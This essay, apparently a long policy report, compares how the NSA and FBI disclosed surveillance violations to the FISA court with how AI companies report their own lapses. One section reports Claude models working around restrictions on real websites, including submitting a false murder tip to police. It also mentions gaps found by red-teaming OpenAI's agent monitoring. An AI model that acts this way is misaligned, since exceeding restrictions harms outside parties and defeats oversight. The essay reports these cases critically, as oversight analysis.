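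The figure for wholly domestic messages is closer to a maximum than a best estimate, and Lawfare observed that it was a minuscule share of the more than 250 million internet communications the NSA collected each year under Section 702. But the court had approved the program on the understanding that wholly domestic messages would be collected only in "theoretically possible" cases. The court could test the new figure only by questioning the agency that had misinformed it.

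In footnote 14 of the opinion, Bates wrote that he was "troubled" to learn, for the third time in less than three years, of "a substantial misrepresentation regarding the scope of a major collection program". The first two he listed concerned the phone records and the internet metadata. He then ruled that the NSA's rules for handling the bundles violated FISA and the Fourth Amendment.

The NSA never stopped the collection, but it wrote stricter rules, which the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved on November 30. They included a ban on all searches of upstream data using terms that identified Americans.

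### Searches the NSA had promised not to run

The NSA's inspector general reviewed searches from the first three months of 2015 and found that analysts had violated the ban on using Americans' details to search upstream data. The agency's compliance office found more improper searches later in 2015 and in 2016. The court had heard about some violations of this kind but did not know how common they were.

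The government did not mention either review at a hearing Judge Rosemary Collyer held on October 4, 2016, partly about compliance problems. It told the court about them on October 24, two days before Collyer's deadline for deciding whether to renew Section 702 collection for another year. At a second hearing, on October 26, she attributed the omission to an institutional "lack of candor" at the NSA and called the searches "a very serious Fourth Amendment issue".

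The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court described the next six months in its opinion of April 26, 2017. The NSA mainly blamed human error, but it also admitted that some of its tools searched upstream data unless the analyst opted out, a bad default that the FBI also kept until 2021. In mid-March, almost five months after reporting the problem to the court, the NSA was still trying to identify every system that stored the data.

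Collyer extended her deadline twice, the second time by less than the government wanted. On March 30 the government proposed a more drastic solution, under which the NSA would stop collecting messages that merely mentioned a target and would destroy the raw upstream data it had already collected. Collecting those messages had caused most of the problems with bundles. Collyer approved the renewal on those terms.

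The NSA had known about the improper searches for much of 2016. One of its lawyers later had to explain to the Senate a ten-month delay in reporting them, according to *NSA’s Unsatisfying Response to Rosemary Collyer’s “Lack of Candor” Accusations*, a post on emptywheel, a blog that often criticizes the agency. Collyer's opinion mentions two more late reports. The NSA took eleven months to report that it had mislabeled some upstream messages, and partly blamed the delay on its work on a remedy. Collyer was unpersuaded, because the court wants a first notice while an agency is still investigating. The other report was five months late, which the government blamed on an office reorganization.

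### How long the court waited

The table shows how much time passed between the start of each violation and the day the court heard about it.

| Violation | Began | Who found it | Court told | Delay | What the court did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert list for phone records | May 2006 | Justice Department lawyers, at an NSA briefing | January 15, 2009 | 2 years 7 months | Let collection continue, but took away routine searching for about six months |
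| Unauthorized internet metadata | July 2004 | The NSA, after a full review | After August 11, 2009 (exact date still secret) | More than 5 years | Allowed part of an expanded program in July 2010 |
| Upstream bundles | Before September 2008 | The government | May 2, 2011 | At least 2 years 7 months | Ruled the handling rules unlawful, then approved stricter ones eight weeks later |
| Banned searches of upstream data | By March 2015 | The NSA's inspector general and compliance office | October 24, 2016 | At least 1 year 6 months | Postponed its decision twice, then approved a narrower program |

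The delays came at different stages in the two cases. The government took more than two and a half years to notice the alert list violation and six days to report it. The NSA noticed the banned searches sooner but apparently kept them from the court for most of a year. Better training and technical reviews could help an organization notice violations sooner, but they would do little about delays in reporting, because the people responsible already have the information.

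More recent figures cover a much more routine kind of report. If the NSA learns that a target is in the United States or is an American, it must stop collecting and notify the Justice Department and the Director of National Intelligence's office within five business days. In August 2024 the agency began moving these reports to a new computer system. Late notices rose from 63 in the three months ending in August to 889 in the next three, with an average delay of about 11 business days.

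The government told the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court that the NSA was not making more mistakes, only reporting them late. In its March 2025 opinion, the court ordered the government to report further on the delays and approved another year of collection. A two-week delay is much shorter than five years, but the two figures measure different things. The NSA can be late with a notice only after somebody has spotted the problem, so figures on late notices don't measure violations that nobody has noticed.

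### Confession and approval

DeLong and Hennessey date the beginning of modern compliance at the NSA to the events of 2009. They insist that nobody lied, and the record of the alert list supports them, because an agency trying to deceive the court would be unlikely to have explained the list to the Justice Department's lawyers in detail and then confirmed it in writing. Peter Swire, a privacy scholar who served on President Obama's surveillance review group, reviewed the same cases in testimony that the law firm Alston & Bird published, and also concluded that the court's oversight was effective.

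The NSA also appointed a director of compliance and agreed to clear important legal interpretations with the Justice Department. It introduced a procedure called Verification of Accuracy, in which the staff who run a system help check what the agency tells the court about it. That procedure addressed the failure behind the false report of August 2006.

The banned searches are much harder for the defenders to explain. The government did not mention the NSA's reviews at a hearing on October 4, 2016, and did not tell the court about them until October 24. DeLong and Hennessey published their article between those dates, on October 7. Both had left the agency and presumably knew nothing about this. But the compliance program they praised was seven years old by then, and a misunderstanding between lawyers and engineers cannot explain why the government did not mention the reviews at the hearing.

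Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center for Justice, a critic of the program, reads the record very differently. In Just Security's *The FISA Court's 702 Opinions, Part I*, she counts the court's 2018 ruling on the FBI's searches as the fourth major opinion in ten years to document substantial violations of Section 702's privacy rules, and complains that the court's remedy was merely more record-keeping. She also argues that upstream collection had been unconstitutional for eight years, because analysts had ignored the ban on searches that was supposed to cure a constitutional violation.

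Her complaint that approval keeps following violations fits all four NSA cases. The court never permanently ended a program because of violations the government reported. One reason is that postponing a decision does the agencies very little harm. According to ODNI's *Release of the FISC Opinion Approving the 2016 Section 702 Certifications*, the previous year's certifications stayed in force while Collyer waited for answers, so the NSA could keep collecting for the whole six months. Withholding approval, her most obvious threat, was therefore weaker than it looks.

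Despite the approvals, the NSA lost its routine access to the phone records for half a year. It also stopped collecting messages that only mention a target, which it had defended as a valuable source since 2008. Congress later required the government to get the court's permission before resuming that practice, and Section 702 now forbids it. This is one of the few cases where a self-reported violation led to a lasting cut in what an agency collected.

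The court can also refuse approval when no one has reported a violation. In February 2025 it rejected parts of the government's rules for a new certification aimed at drug trafficking, because they did not protect Americans' information well enough. That ruling concerned the text of the rules, which the judges could read themselves.

The court also has reason to go easy on agencies that confess. Walton asked in January 2009 whether the court should act against the people responsible for the false reports, but his March order punished no one. If judges ended programs or careers after every confession, officials would have a strong reason to investigate less and describe their findings more vaguely. The court arguably gets more information because it is lenient. But an agency can expect to keep most of a program even if it reports a violation years late, so it has little reason to hurry. The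 court would do better to penalize late reporting more heavily than the violation itself, but its response to lateness has rarely gone beyond written criticism.

### Anthropic reports on itself

An AI company that breaks its own safety framework usually has no judge to report the violation to. It can inform its board or the public, or it can stay silent. Anthropic has still disclosed some of its own lapses.

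The clearest example came with the second version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic (2024) reported that a review of its first year under the policy found a few cases where it had not met the full requirements. It had finished one set of model tests three days late and had been unclear about where to record changes to its tests. In some tests, it might have gotten slightly better performance out of the model with standard techniques, so the results could have understated the model's abilities.

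Anthropic judged that all of these lapses posed minimal risk. That is probably right, but nobody outside the company had checked, and publishing a list of small lapses does a company little harm. Anthropic also concluded that its policy needed more flexibility, so it extended one deadline by three months in the same revision where it reported missing that deadline by three days.

A later disclosure was more serious. On October 9, 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, the model had encountered a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all of its internal evaluations.

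In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, and the police system marked it as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Fortune, October 2026).

Two months is short compared with the NSA's delays, and Anthropic published the case itself. But the NSA's violations took place inside a classified system, whereas this one sent a false tip to a police department. The tip went to the spam folder, so the police had little reason to look into it, and they could not have known that an AI company's test had produced it. They depended on Anthropic to tell them, as the surveillance court depends on the NSA. A false tip about a murder can also do harm within days, by sending detectives after an innocent person.

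Anthropic's decision to cut off internet access was a stronger response than the NSA's first attempt to patch the alert list, because Anthropic did not have to predict every way a model might misbehave on a live website. The NSA repeatedly thought it had identified every system that a change should cover and was wrong, which suggests asking next whether Anthropic has identified all of its own.

### What the law makes companies report

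Three sets of rules now turn some of this voluntary reporting into a duty.

| Law | In force | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it; alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due in January 2027 | Report a safety incident to the state within 72 hours of determining that it happened |
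| EU AI Act | August 2025, with enforcement powers from August 2026 | Report serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay" |

The EU's code of practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed, replaces "undue delay" with specific deadlines. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of model weights, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

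These deadlines are much tighter than any the NSA met in the four cases, but in California and New York they run only from when the company discovers the incident or determines that it took place. The government's report on the alert list would have met California's 15-day limit with nine days to spare, while the NSA's report on the banned searches would have missed it by a wide margin. Such laws can therefore stop a company from delaying its report of an incident it knows about, but they set no deadline for discovering one.

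The reporting laws also cover a narrow set of events. California's definition of a critical safety incident includes loss of control over a model and unauthorized access to model weights, but only if either causes death or injury. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The false tip in Philadelphia would not qualify. California law did not require Anthropic's most informative disclosure of 2026.

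SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. But a company has no general duty to report that it has broken its framework. It has to report only events that fit the law's definition of an incident. By contrast, the surveillance court's rule requires agencies to report every breach of an order, even if it harmed nobody.

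The first prominent accusation under the California law came from an outside watchdog group, the Midas Project. In February 2026 Fortune reported the group's claim that OpenAI had broken the law when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as High risk for cybersecurity. The group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging work, and that the company had released it without them.

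OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the wording of its framework ambiguous, and said it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that had High cyber capability and could also work independently for long periods. It did not think GPT-5.3-Codex could work independently for that long.

OpenAI may well have meant this all along, and the NSA's lawyers seem to have sincerely believed that "archived data" excluded incoming records. Sincerity makes an overseer's job harder, because a company will not report a violation if it thinks its reading of the rule is correct. The Midas Project could raise the issue only because OpenAI had published both its framework and its account of the model's safety. An outsider would have nothing to compare for rules a company keeps to itself, such as internal limits on what models may do during testing.

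A company could find and report violations sooner by having its engineers check every public description of its safeguards, as the NSA began to do after 2009. For each incident, it could also publish the dates when the problem began and when someone noticed it, so that readers could tell whether the delay was in detecting the problem or in reporting it.

The NSA's record suggests that AI companies will usually take longer to notice a violation than to report it, especially now that the law sets deadlines for reporting. This leads to a prediction about the first five cases after December 2026 in which Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind discloses a breach of its own safety rules, or an unauthorized action by one of its models on someone else's systems, and gives enough dates to calculate the delay. In at least three, more than 60 days will have passed between the start of the problem and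 the company's first report to anyone outside, and the company will have been unaware of the problem for most of that time. Quick reports in most cases would suggest that the companies monitor their own systems much better than the NSA did. Long delays after the company knew would be a worse sign, because they would resemble the silence at Collyer's hearing in October 2016.

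## Counting violations, and what the counts miss

The government reports individual violations and also publishes how often its agencies follow the rules. By the official count, 98.6 percent of the FBI's searches for Americans complied in the year after April 2024. Reviewers calculate such a rate by dividing the number of searches that passed by the number they examined. A search that the software never recorded appears in neither number, so it cannot lower the rate even if it broke the rules.

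A compliance rate therefore describes only the activity that somebody logged. It is a good guide to the rest if the agency logged nearly everything, or if the unlogged activity was similar. The records of the NSA and the FBI give reasons to doubt both.

### 2,776 incidents in one year

In an internal audit, the NSA (2012) counted 2,776 compliance incidents in the year to March 2012. Gellman (2013) made the audit public in *NSA broke privacy rules thousands of times per year, audit finds*, a Washington Post article that used documents from Edward Snowden. About three-quarters of the incidents arose under Executive Order 12333, which no court supervises, and the other 719 under FISA.

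About two-thirds of the 865 incidents in the last quarter were "roamers", cases in which a foreign target's phone became active inside the United States. Analysts seldom know a target's travel plans, and the NSA's compliance staff called these incidents largely unpreventable. They attributed that quarter's 11 percent rise in incidents to roamers, and thought Chinese travelers visiting friends and family for the Lunar New Year might be the cause. Errors in one program for tapping international cables rose from 7 to 27 because the staff had changed how they counted them.

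The mix of recorded incidents also depended on what the NSA could detect. Automated alerts caught 553 of the 865, most of them through tools such as a register of phones visiting a mobile network. Detecting improper database searches depended more on people, and auditors found 70 of the 115 that quarter. Roamers may dominate the list partly because the NSA had a good way to detect them automatically.

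A single incident could be a mistyped email address or 3,032 files of phone records that the NSA had kept beyond the court's five-year limit, with an undisclosed number of calls in each file. The number of incidents therefore gives little idea of how many Americans the violations affected.

The audit covered only the NSA's headquarters at Fort Meade and other sites in the Washington area. Three officials told Gellman that the count would be substantially higher if it included the agency's other units and regional collection centers. The count also left out mistakes that did not meet the definition of an incident. In 2008 the NSA intercepted a "large number" of calls from Washington because a programming error confused the city's area code, 202, with Egypt's country code, 20. The agency decided that it had nothing to report because the error involved only metadata, and its oversight staff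 never received the internal review of the error.

### One hundred errors in 20 million searches

John DeLong, the NSA's director of compliance, answered the Post's story the same day. In the NSA's *Press Briefing* (2013), he told reporters that the audit listed about 100 improper database searches, while NSA staff ran about 20 million searches a month. He put the error rate at 0.0005 percent.

DeLong had divided a quarter's errors by a month's searches. Using three months of searches lowers the rate to about 0.0002 percent, so his mistake made the agency look worse. The larger problem is that he divided only the 100 improper searches that somebody had caught by all 20 million searches. The rate means little unless we know how many of those 20 million anyone checked.

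Suppose auditors checked one search in every thousand, or 60,000 in a quarter. The 70 improper searches they found would imply an error rate of about 0.12 percent, roughly 600 times DeLong's rate. The NSA did not say how much its auditors reviewed, so the real rate could be between these two figures or outside them. DeLong's rate also left out that quarter's 750 incidents that did not involve database searches.

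His stronger arguments were that none of the incidents in the audit was deliberate, that many involved foreigners, and that the NSA often removed the data before an analyst saw it. He also pointed out that the agency had produced the audit to find its own mistakes. An agency that stopped looking would report fewer incidents, so a high count can be a sign of diligence. The NSA quadrupled its oversight staff after the violations of 2009, and the number of incidents then rose through 2011 and early 2012. Outsiders cannot tell from the totals whether analysts were making more mistakes or the larger staff was catching more of them.

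Some counts depend almost entirely on people admitting their own mistakes. GAO (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, examined FBI "assessments", inquiries that agents can open without evidence of a crime. The FBI relies on its staff to report when they break the rules for these inquiries. It acknowledges that this probably undercounts violations, but has not studied whether another method would find more.

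### The filter nobody counted as a search

By 2024, this problem seemed to have been solved for the FBI's searches of Section 702 data. The software recorded each search, and the National Security Division (NSD) reviewed every one that the FBI had labeled as a search for an American, but the FBI's main system also had a filter.

An agent could open a case or a target's email address and see a list of everyone who had been in contact with the target. At least one version of the list showed how often each person appeared. The agent could then select a name and read that person's messages. The FBI's software treated this as sorting material the agent had already found. But if the person was an American, the agent had picked an American's messages out of the collection. The rules on US-person queries are meant to control this kind of selection.

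NSD's lawyers cannot use the system, but they sometimes watch FBI employees use it during reviews and training visits, and have occasionally spotted features that break the rules. They learned of the filter in about August 2024 and promptly told the court. In February 2025, after studying how it worked, NSD reported that selecting a name was a new search, with that person's account as the search term.

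By then it was too late to check how agents had used the filter. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court recorded in March 2025 that NSD had no historical data for judging those searches, so NSD could only reason from the filter's design. The filter always narrowed an existing search, so if the original search was proper, "most, but not necessarily all" of the filtered ones would probably have met the legal standard too. But the searches for Americans had probably broken the rules on approval, written reasons and record-keeping, because the software had never prompted agents for any of these.

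The FBI switched the filter off in early 2025. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, the FBI then rebuilt the filter so that each use counts as a search and brings up the usual prompts, and turned it back on later that year.

The software that counted searches also prompted agents to justify them, so any search it missed also bypassed the safeguards. From April 2024, an agent needed a lawyer's approval to type an American's name into the search box, but could select the same name from the filter's list without approval. No public evidence shows that agents used the filter to avoid the paperwork, but they had an incentive to do so for most of the year covered by the FBI's 98.6 percent figure.

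### A second ruling, known only from the press

The court apparently returned to the subject on March 17, 2026. Its opinion is still secret, so this account relies on press reports. Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* cites a person familiar with the ruling, who said the judge had raised concerns about filtering tools at the FBI, the NSA and other agencies. According to unclassified administration talking points obtained by the outlet, the agencies' proposed approach "could present deficiencies", and the government had until April 16 to appeal or correct the problem.

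The New York Times, quoted in The American Prospect (2026), also reported that the judge regarded narrowing a foreign target's messages to those of one American as a US-person query, and had ordered the agencies to "re-engineer the filter tools". Nextgov/FCW could not independently confirm those details.

The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026) describes a second FBI filter that stayed in use after the first was switched off, apparently with the Justice Department's approval, and similar tools at the NSA and CIA. The short briefing draws on the Times and the Washington Post, and the Brennan Center wants agencies to get a warrant for these searches.

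If this is right, better auditing would not have fixed the count. NSD's auditors could have carefully examined every recorded search and still missed these, because their own department did not consider them searches. The NSA's lawyers made a similar mistake when they decided that records still arriving were not "archived data".

### What 98.6 percent leaves open

The official figure comes from 9,089 searches that the FBI labeled as being for Americans, 127 of which broke the rules. ODNI's *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers* accurately labels its more recent compliance rate of 98.9 percent as covering "FBI-Identified" searches reviewed by NSD. Readers who see only the large number will miss that restriction.

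PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) is also favorable. It puts compliance at 98.5 percent for April to November 2024 and concludes that the privacy risks from the FBI's filter were "likely to have been minimal". Except in rare cases, the filter's results would have overlapped heavily with those of the search before it. The board's staff wrote the report, and the board had too few members to vote on it. The staff published it 16 days after the secret opinion but evaluated the procedures the court had approved in 2025.

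The staff reasonably argue that the filter gave agents little they could not have found by scrolling through a target's messages. But scrolling is slow, and an agent who scrolls is not singling anyone out. Readers also cannot tell from this argument which Americans the agents selected, or why.

The Brennan Center objects that nobody can know how many US-person queries the FBI ran in 2024, so the reported fall in searches and the reported rise in compliance are both unreliable. The objection is right about the compliance rate but less persuasive about the fall in searches. The filter would have to account for more than 50,000 uncounted searches to cancel out the drop in the FBI's count between 2023 and 2024. No public evidence suggests use on that scale or rules it out. If agents also used the filter in earlier years, those totals are too low as well, and the trend could still be roughly correct.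 The Brennan Center also calls the FBI's conduct "evasion", which implies an intent that the evidence does not establish.

If the FBI ran as many uncounted searches for Americans as the 9,089 it counted, and a tenth of the uncounted ones broke the rules, that would add about 909 violations to the 127 already counted. The total would be 1,036 violations in 18,178 searches, and compliance would fall to about 94.3 percent. The table shows the result under other assumptions.

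| Uncounted searches | Compliance if 1.4 percent of them broke the rules | If a tenth did | If all did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 909 | 98.6 percent | 97.8 percent | 89.6 percent |
| 9,089 | 98.6 percent | 94.3 percent | 49.3 percent |
| 18,178 | 98.6 percent | 92.9 percent | 32.9 percent |

Uncounted searches distort the compliance rate when they are numerous and break the rules more often than counted ones. If they break the rules equally often, the rate stays the same however many there are.

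The last column is arguably the fairest comparison, even if it looks absurd. The official 98.6 percent treats a search without a lawyer's approval as a violation, and 49 of the 127 violations were of that kind. Searches for Americans through the filter would almost all have lacked approval, though most of them probably met the legal standard itself. The same searches could therefore pass or fail depending on which rule the reviewer applies, however many there were.

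Mislabeling leaves a smaller gap in the count. When an agent marks an American as a foreigner, the search drops out of the 9,089. NSD reviewed searches labeled as being for foreigners and found 66 such mistakes, or about 0.6 percent. Even that low rate matters, because the FBI runs many more searches for foreigners than for Americans. At this rate, every 100,000 searches labeled as being for foreigners would include about 600 for Americans.

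### Four errors in 498 searches

NSD reviewed only some of the searches labeled as being for foreigners. In one check, it randomly sampled 498 of these searches from May and June 2024, drawn from 45 field offices and seven headquarters units. Four (0.8 percent) broke the rules.

Because the sample is small, NSD's finding of four errors in 498 searches is consistent with a true error rate anywhere from roughly 0.2 percent to 2 percent. If the true rate were 2 percent, NSD would expect about ten errors but would still find four or fewer about 3 percent of the time. If it were 0.2 percent, NSD would expect about one error and would find four or more about 2 percent of the time.

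Even this range assumes that errors are spread evenly, and the FBI's were not. A larger set of reviews, which the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court summarized in March 2025, covered 19,364 searches in 17 field divisions. Of these, 171, or 0.9 percent, failed the legal standard. But one division, which ran just 396 of the searches (2 percent), accounted for 46 of the failures, more than a quarter of the total. Its failure rate was 11.6 percent. A small national sample could easily miss an office like that, and a low overall failure rate can hide it even after reviewers have found it.

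Random sampling also misses any search that is not in the records being sampled. NSD could draw only from the FBI's records, which did not include searches made with the filter, so even a sample ten times as large would have missed them.

### How much of their own activity AI companies check

An AI company that claims to follow its safety policy also needs to explain what it has counted, which might be model releases, training runs, or each time its employees use a model inside the company. A company might release a dozen models in a year while its staff start thousands of tasks with AI agents every day, so a review of every release could still miss most of what its models do.

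Releases are the easiest to count, because customers notice a new model. But a count of decisions by OpenAI and Microsoft's joint safety board would not have included Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India, which never went to the board. Internal use of a model is much harder for outsiders to see, and Anthropic's Risk Reports may cover it only afterward.

In October 2026, METR reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* that OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents had coverage gaps. OpenAI responded in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* that it now monitors every evaluation and every reinforcement learning run (training that rewards a model for good results) for models at least as capable as Astra.

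That is a better answer than a compliance rate, because it defines the activity that OpenAI is supposed to cover. It also shows that weaker models fall outside the commitment. Those models can cause trouble too. Claude Haiku 4.5, which sent the false murder tip to the Philadelphia police, is one of Anthropic's small models. A monitor can also miss violations in the runs it covers, so a company needs to measure its detection rate separately from its coverage.

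A company cannot find unlogged activity by studying its logs. NSD discovered the FBI's problematic features by watching people work, and an AI company's reviewers could similarly sit with researchers, list every way of running a model, and check which ones leave a record. For instance, an engineer who loads a model's weights directly for an experiment may bypass the interface that normally saves conversations.

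AI companies also have a way to estimate unlogged use that the FBI lacked. Large models take a lot of computing power to run, and companies track it closely because it is expensive. A company could compare the total computing time on its chips with the time used by logged training runs and internal tasks. The difference would give a rough upper limit on unlogged use. This would work well for large training runs but poorly for a few brief conversations, which use too little computing power to stand out.

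Companies, like NSD, should be cautious about small samples. Suppose reviewers pick 300 agent tasks at random and find no violations. If one task in 100 involved a violation, they would still have about a 5 percent chance of getting that result. At that rate, a million tasks would include 10,000 violations. A company that reports a clean sample should therefore publish the sample's size, how reviewers chose it, and which activity they could not have sampled.

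The filter case suggests that a gap in the logs can last until somebody from another office happens to notice it, and that by then nobody can reconstruct what happened. By the end of 2028, at least two of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind will therefore have acknowledged that some training runs, internal uses or releases covered by their own safety rules went unlogged or unmonitored for at least 90 days. At least one of the companies will also have acknowledged that it cannot determine how many violations occurred during the gap. The gaps that METR reported in 2026 do not count. The prediction fails if either part is false. Failure would be good news about a company that had let outsiders test its coverage, but it would mean little for any other company, because its staff might not know about its gaps.

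## Inspectors, outside reviewers and whistleblowers

Justice Department lawyers learned about the FBI's filter because they happened to be watching when someone used it. Even honest paperwork would not have revealed the problem.

Inspectors general and a privacy board check compliance at the intelligence agencies, and the FBI created its own audit office in 2020. AI companies give access to outside evaluators such as METR and assign oversight duties to trustees and directors. Employees sometimes report problems without being asked. How much all these people achieve depends heavily on what they can see, who can remove them and whether they can publish their findings.

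| Reviewer | Access | Who appoints and can remove them | Can they publish? | A documented result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department inspector general | Department records, by law | President appoints with Senate consent, and can remove | Yes, after a classification review | Exposed improper FBI demands for phone records in 2007 |
| FBI Office of Internal Auditing | The FBI's search records | The FBI | No, it reports inside the FBI | Built tools that show managers their staff's searches |
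| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Agency records, by law | President appoints with Senate consent; removed three members in 2025 | Yes, after a classification review | Found in 2014 that the phone records program lacked a legal basis |
| METR at Anthropic | Whatever Anthropic agrees to show | METR chooses its staff; Anthropic decides whether to let them in | Yes, but Anthropic can redact | Challenged Anthropic's account of how fast AI was speeding up its research |
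| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Risk Reports and the decisions based on them | Trustees choose their successors | No regular public reports | Has appointed directors |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Safety information from the company | OpenAI's directors | Its proceedings are confidential | None made public |

### Inspectors general

Congress passed the Inspector General Act in 1978, the same year as FISA, but did not extend it to the Justice Department until 1988. In March 2007, the department's inspector general reported that FBI agents had sent three phone companies at least 739 "exigent letters" between 2003 and 2005. The letters asked for records urgently and usually promised that a subpoena would follow. Often there was no emergency, and nobody had requested a subpoena. The letters covered more than 3,000 phone numbers. The FBI banned them that month and set up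 a compliance office later that year.

Congress ordered this investigation when it renewed the Patriot Act. The inspector general could carry it out because the law gives the office access to the Justice Department's files. But from 2010, the FBI held back some kinds of records until its lawyers had reviewed them, and in 2015 the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the department could lawfully withhold some of them altogether. Congress overrode that opinion in December 2016. The Attorney General can still stop an inspector general's investigation to protect national security secrets, but has to tell Congress.

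Removing an inspector general is easier than removing the office's powers. On January 24, 2025, four days after returning to the White House, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email. The law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons, and Trump gave neither. One of those dismissed was Robert Storch at the Defense Department, who had been the NSA's inspector general when that office reported that analysts were running searches without their lawyers' approval.

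Eight of the dismissed officials sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that Trump had broken the law but refused to reinstate them, because he could send Congress the required notice and dismiss them again a month later. The notice rule therefore gives Congress time to object but does little to protect an inspector's job.

Michael Horowitz, the Justice Department's inspector general, survived the dismissals and left in June 2025 for a similar post at the Federal Reserve. His old office, under an acting head, published its review of the FBI's searches in October. It had interviewed 26 people from the FBI and the department, and it criticized the FBI's treatment of its own auditors, so the office was still publishing criticism after the dismissals. But an inspector who saw 17 colleagues lose their jobs has a reason to choose safer subjects, and outsiders would not know which investigations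 were never opened.

### The FBI's own auditors

Attorney General William Barr directed the FBI to create the Office of Internal Auditing in 2020, when the bureau's searches regularly broke the rules. An assistant director was to run the office, and its duties included routine audits of Section 702 searches. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General found that it consistently had more than a dozen vacant positions. The auditors still proposed changes to FBI policy and gave field office managers a near-real-time view of their staff's searches.

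In March 2025 the FBI told the auditors that it would make their office part of its Inspection Division and eliminate the assistant director's post. The assistant director resigned in April, and an acting section chief took over. When the inspector general reported in October, the FBI was still waiting for the department to approve the reorganization.

The FBI had a reasonable argument for some kind of change, because its auditors and the Justice Department's National Security Division (NSD) were both checking every search for an American. NSD officials told the inspector general that the auditors did not know the subject well enough to take over identifying violations and reporting them to the court. The inspector general agreed that the two offices were duplicating effort, but considered the auditors' work vital and wanted them to review other areas.

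The FBI demoted its own auditors through an internal reorganization. It could not have done the same to NSD, which belongs to another part of the department. NSD had also noticed the rise in improper searches around 2016, four years before the FBI had an audit office. An AI company should expect its internal audit team to be useful when managers want to know what their staff are doing, and at risk when managers would rather not know.

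### Advisers and reviewers

In *Institutionalizing Rights in the National Security Executive* (2015), the Stanford law professor Shirin Sinnar tries to explain why only some of the offices that protect rights inside the security agencies have influence. She divides them into internal advisors and external reviewers. Advisors work within an agency and comment on policies early, while they are still easy to change. Reviewers are more independent, examine programs that are already running, and can take their findings to Congress and the public.

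Sinnar's cases suggest that reviewers who can expose a bad policy are more useful than advisors, even though preventing a bad policy is better than exposing one. An advisor can make small improvements to a policy, but the agency's leaders can ignore the advice if they see no political reason to reconsider the policy. A reviewer can give them a reason by telling people who can put political pressure on them.

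Margo Schlanger's example of an advisor is the civil rights office at the Department of Homeland Security, which she once led. The office struggled for influence under several administrations. Some of its outreach began as a way to hear people's complaints about their rights but ended up serving the department's counterterrorism work. In March 2025 the department moved to lay off almost all the office's staff.

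The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, one of the reviewers Sinnar discusses, owed much of its influence to timing. Congress made the board independent in 2007, but presidents and the Senate left it without members for years. Its first full-time chairman took office in May 2013, days before the first story based on Edward Snowden's documents. The leaks created wide demand for an independent opinion of the NSA. In January 2014, three of the board's five members concluded that Section 215 did not adequately support the phone records program and that the program should end. They also found no instance in which the program had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation.

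The Obama administration rejected the board's legal analysis, and the bulk program continued until Congress ended it the following year. This fits another of Sinnar's findings, that neither kind of office usually wins arguments about what the law means, because the agencies' own lawyers and the Office of Legal Counsel outrank them. The board helped end the program by giving opponents good arguments and a respectable source to cite.

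Trump removed the board's three Democratic members in January 2025. One seat was already vacant, so this left one Republican on a board that needs three members to act. Two of the removed members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued and won before Reggie Walton, the judge who had dealt with the NSA's alert list in 2009. An appeals court put the ruling on hold in July 2025.

The board's staff could still collect facts, as their April 2026 report on Section 702 showed. In 2023, a majority of the board's members had urged Congress to require a judge's approval for searches of Section 702 data for information about Americans. But when Congress was again deciding whether to renew the law, the staff could not make that kind of recommendation in the board's name.

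Independence from the agencies makes reviewers stronger, as Sinnar argued before these events, but it also makes them a target for a president who dislikes criticism and can remove them. She did warn that such bodies succeed only with a rare combination of good leaders, good design and favorable politics.

### What official channels did before 2013

Senator Ron Wyden knew about the government's broad reading of "relevant" years before the public did, because he sat on the Senate Intelligence Committee. In May 2011 he warned the Senate that Americans would be stunned and angry when they learned how their government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act. Secrecy rules kept him from saying what the interpretation was, and Congress renewed the provision that week.

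People inside the NSA who used official channels fared worse. In 2002 three recently retired NSA officials and a congressional staff member asked the Defense Department's inspector general to investigate waste in Trailblazer, an expensive project for analyzing intercepted data. Thomas Drake, who still worked at the agency, supplied information. The inspector general's 2004 report supported much of the complaint, but it was classified. In 2007 the FBI searched the homes of all five while looking for the source of a newspaper story about warrantless surveillance. Prosecutors charged Drake under the Espionage Act in 2010. They dropped those charges the next year, and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor.

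By 2013 an intelligence employee could take an "urgent concern" to Congress through an inspector general, and an order by President Obama prohibited retaliation. That order did not properly cover contractors such as Snowden. He says he raised his concerns with colleagues and superiors. The NSA says it found only one relevant email, in which he asked its lawyers whether an executive order could override a statute.

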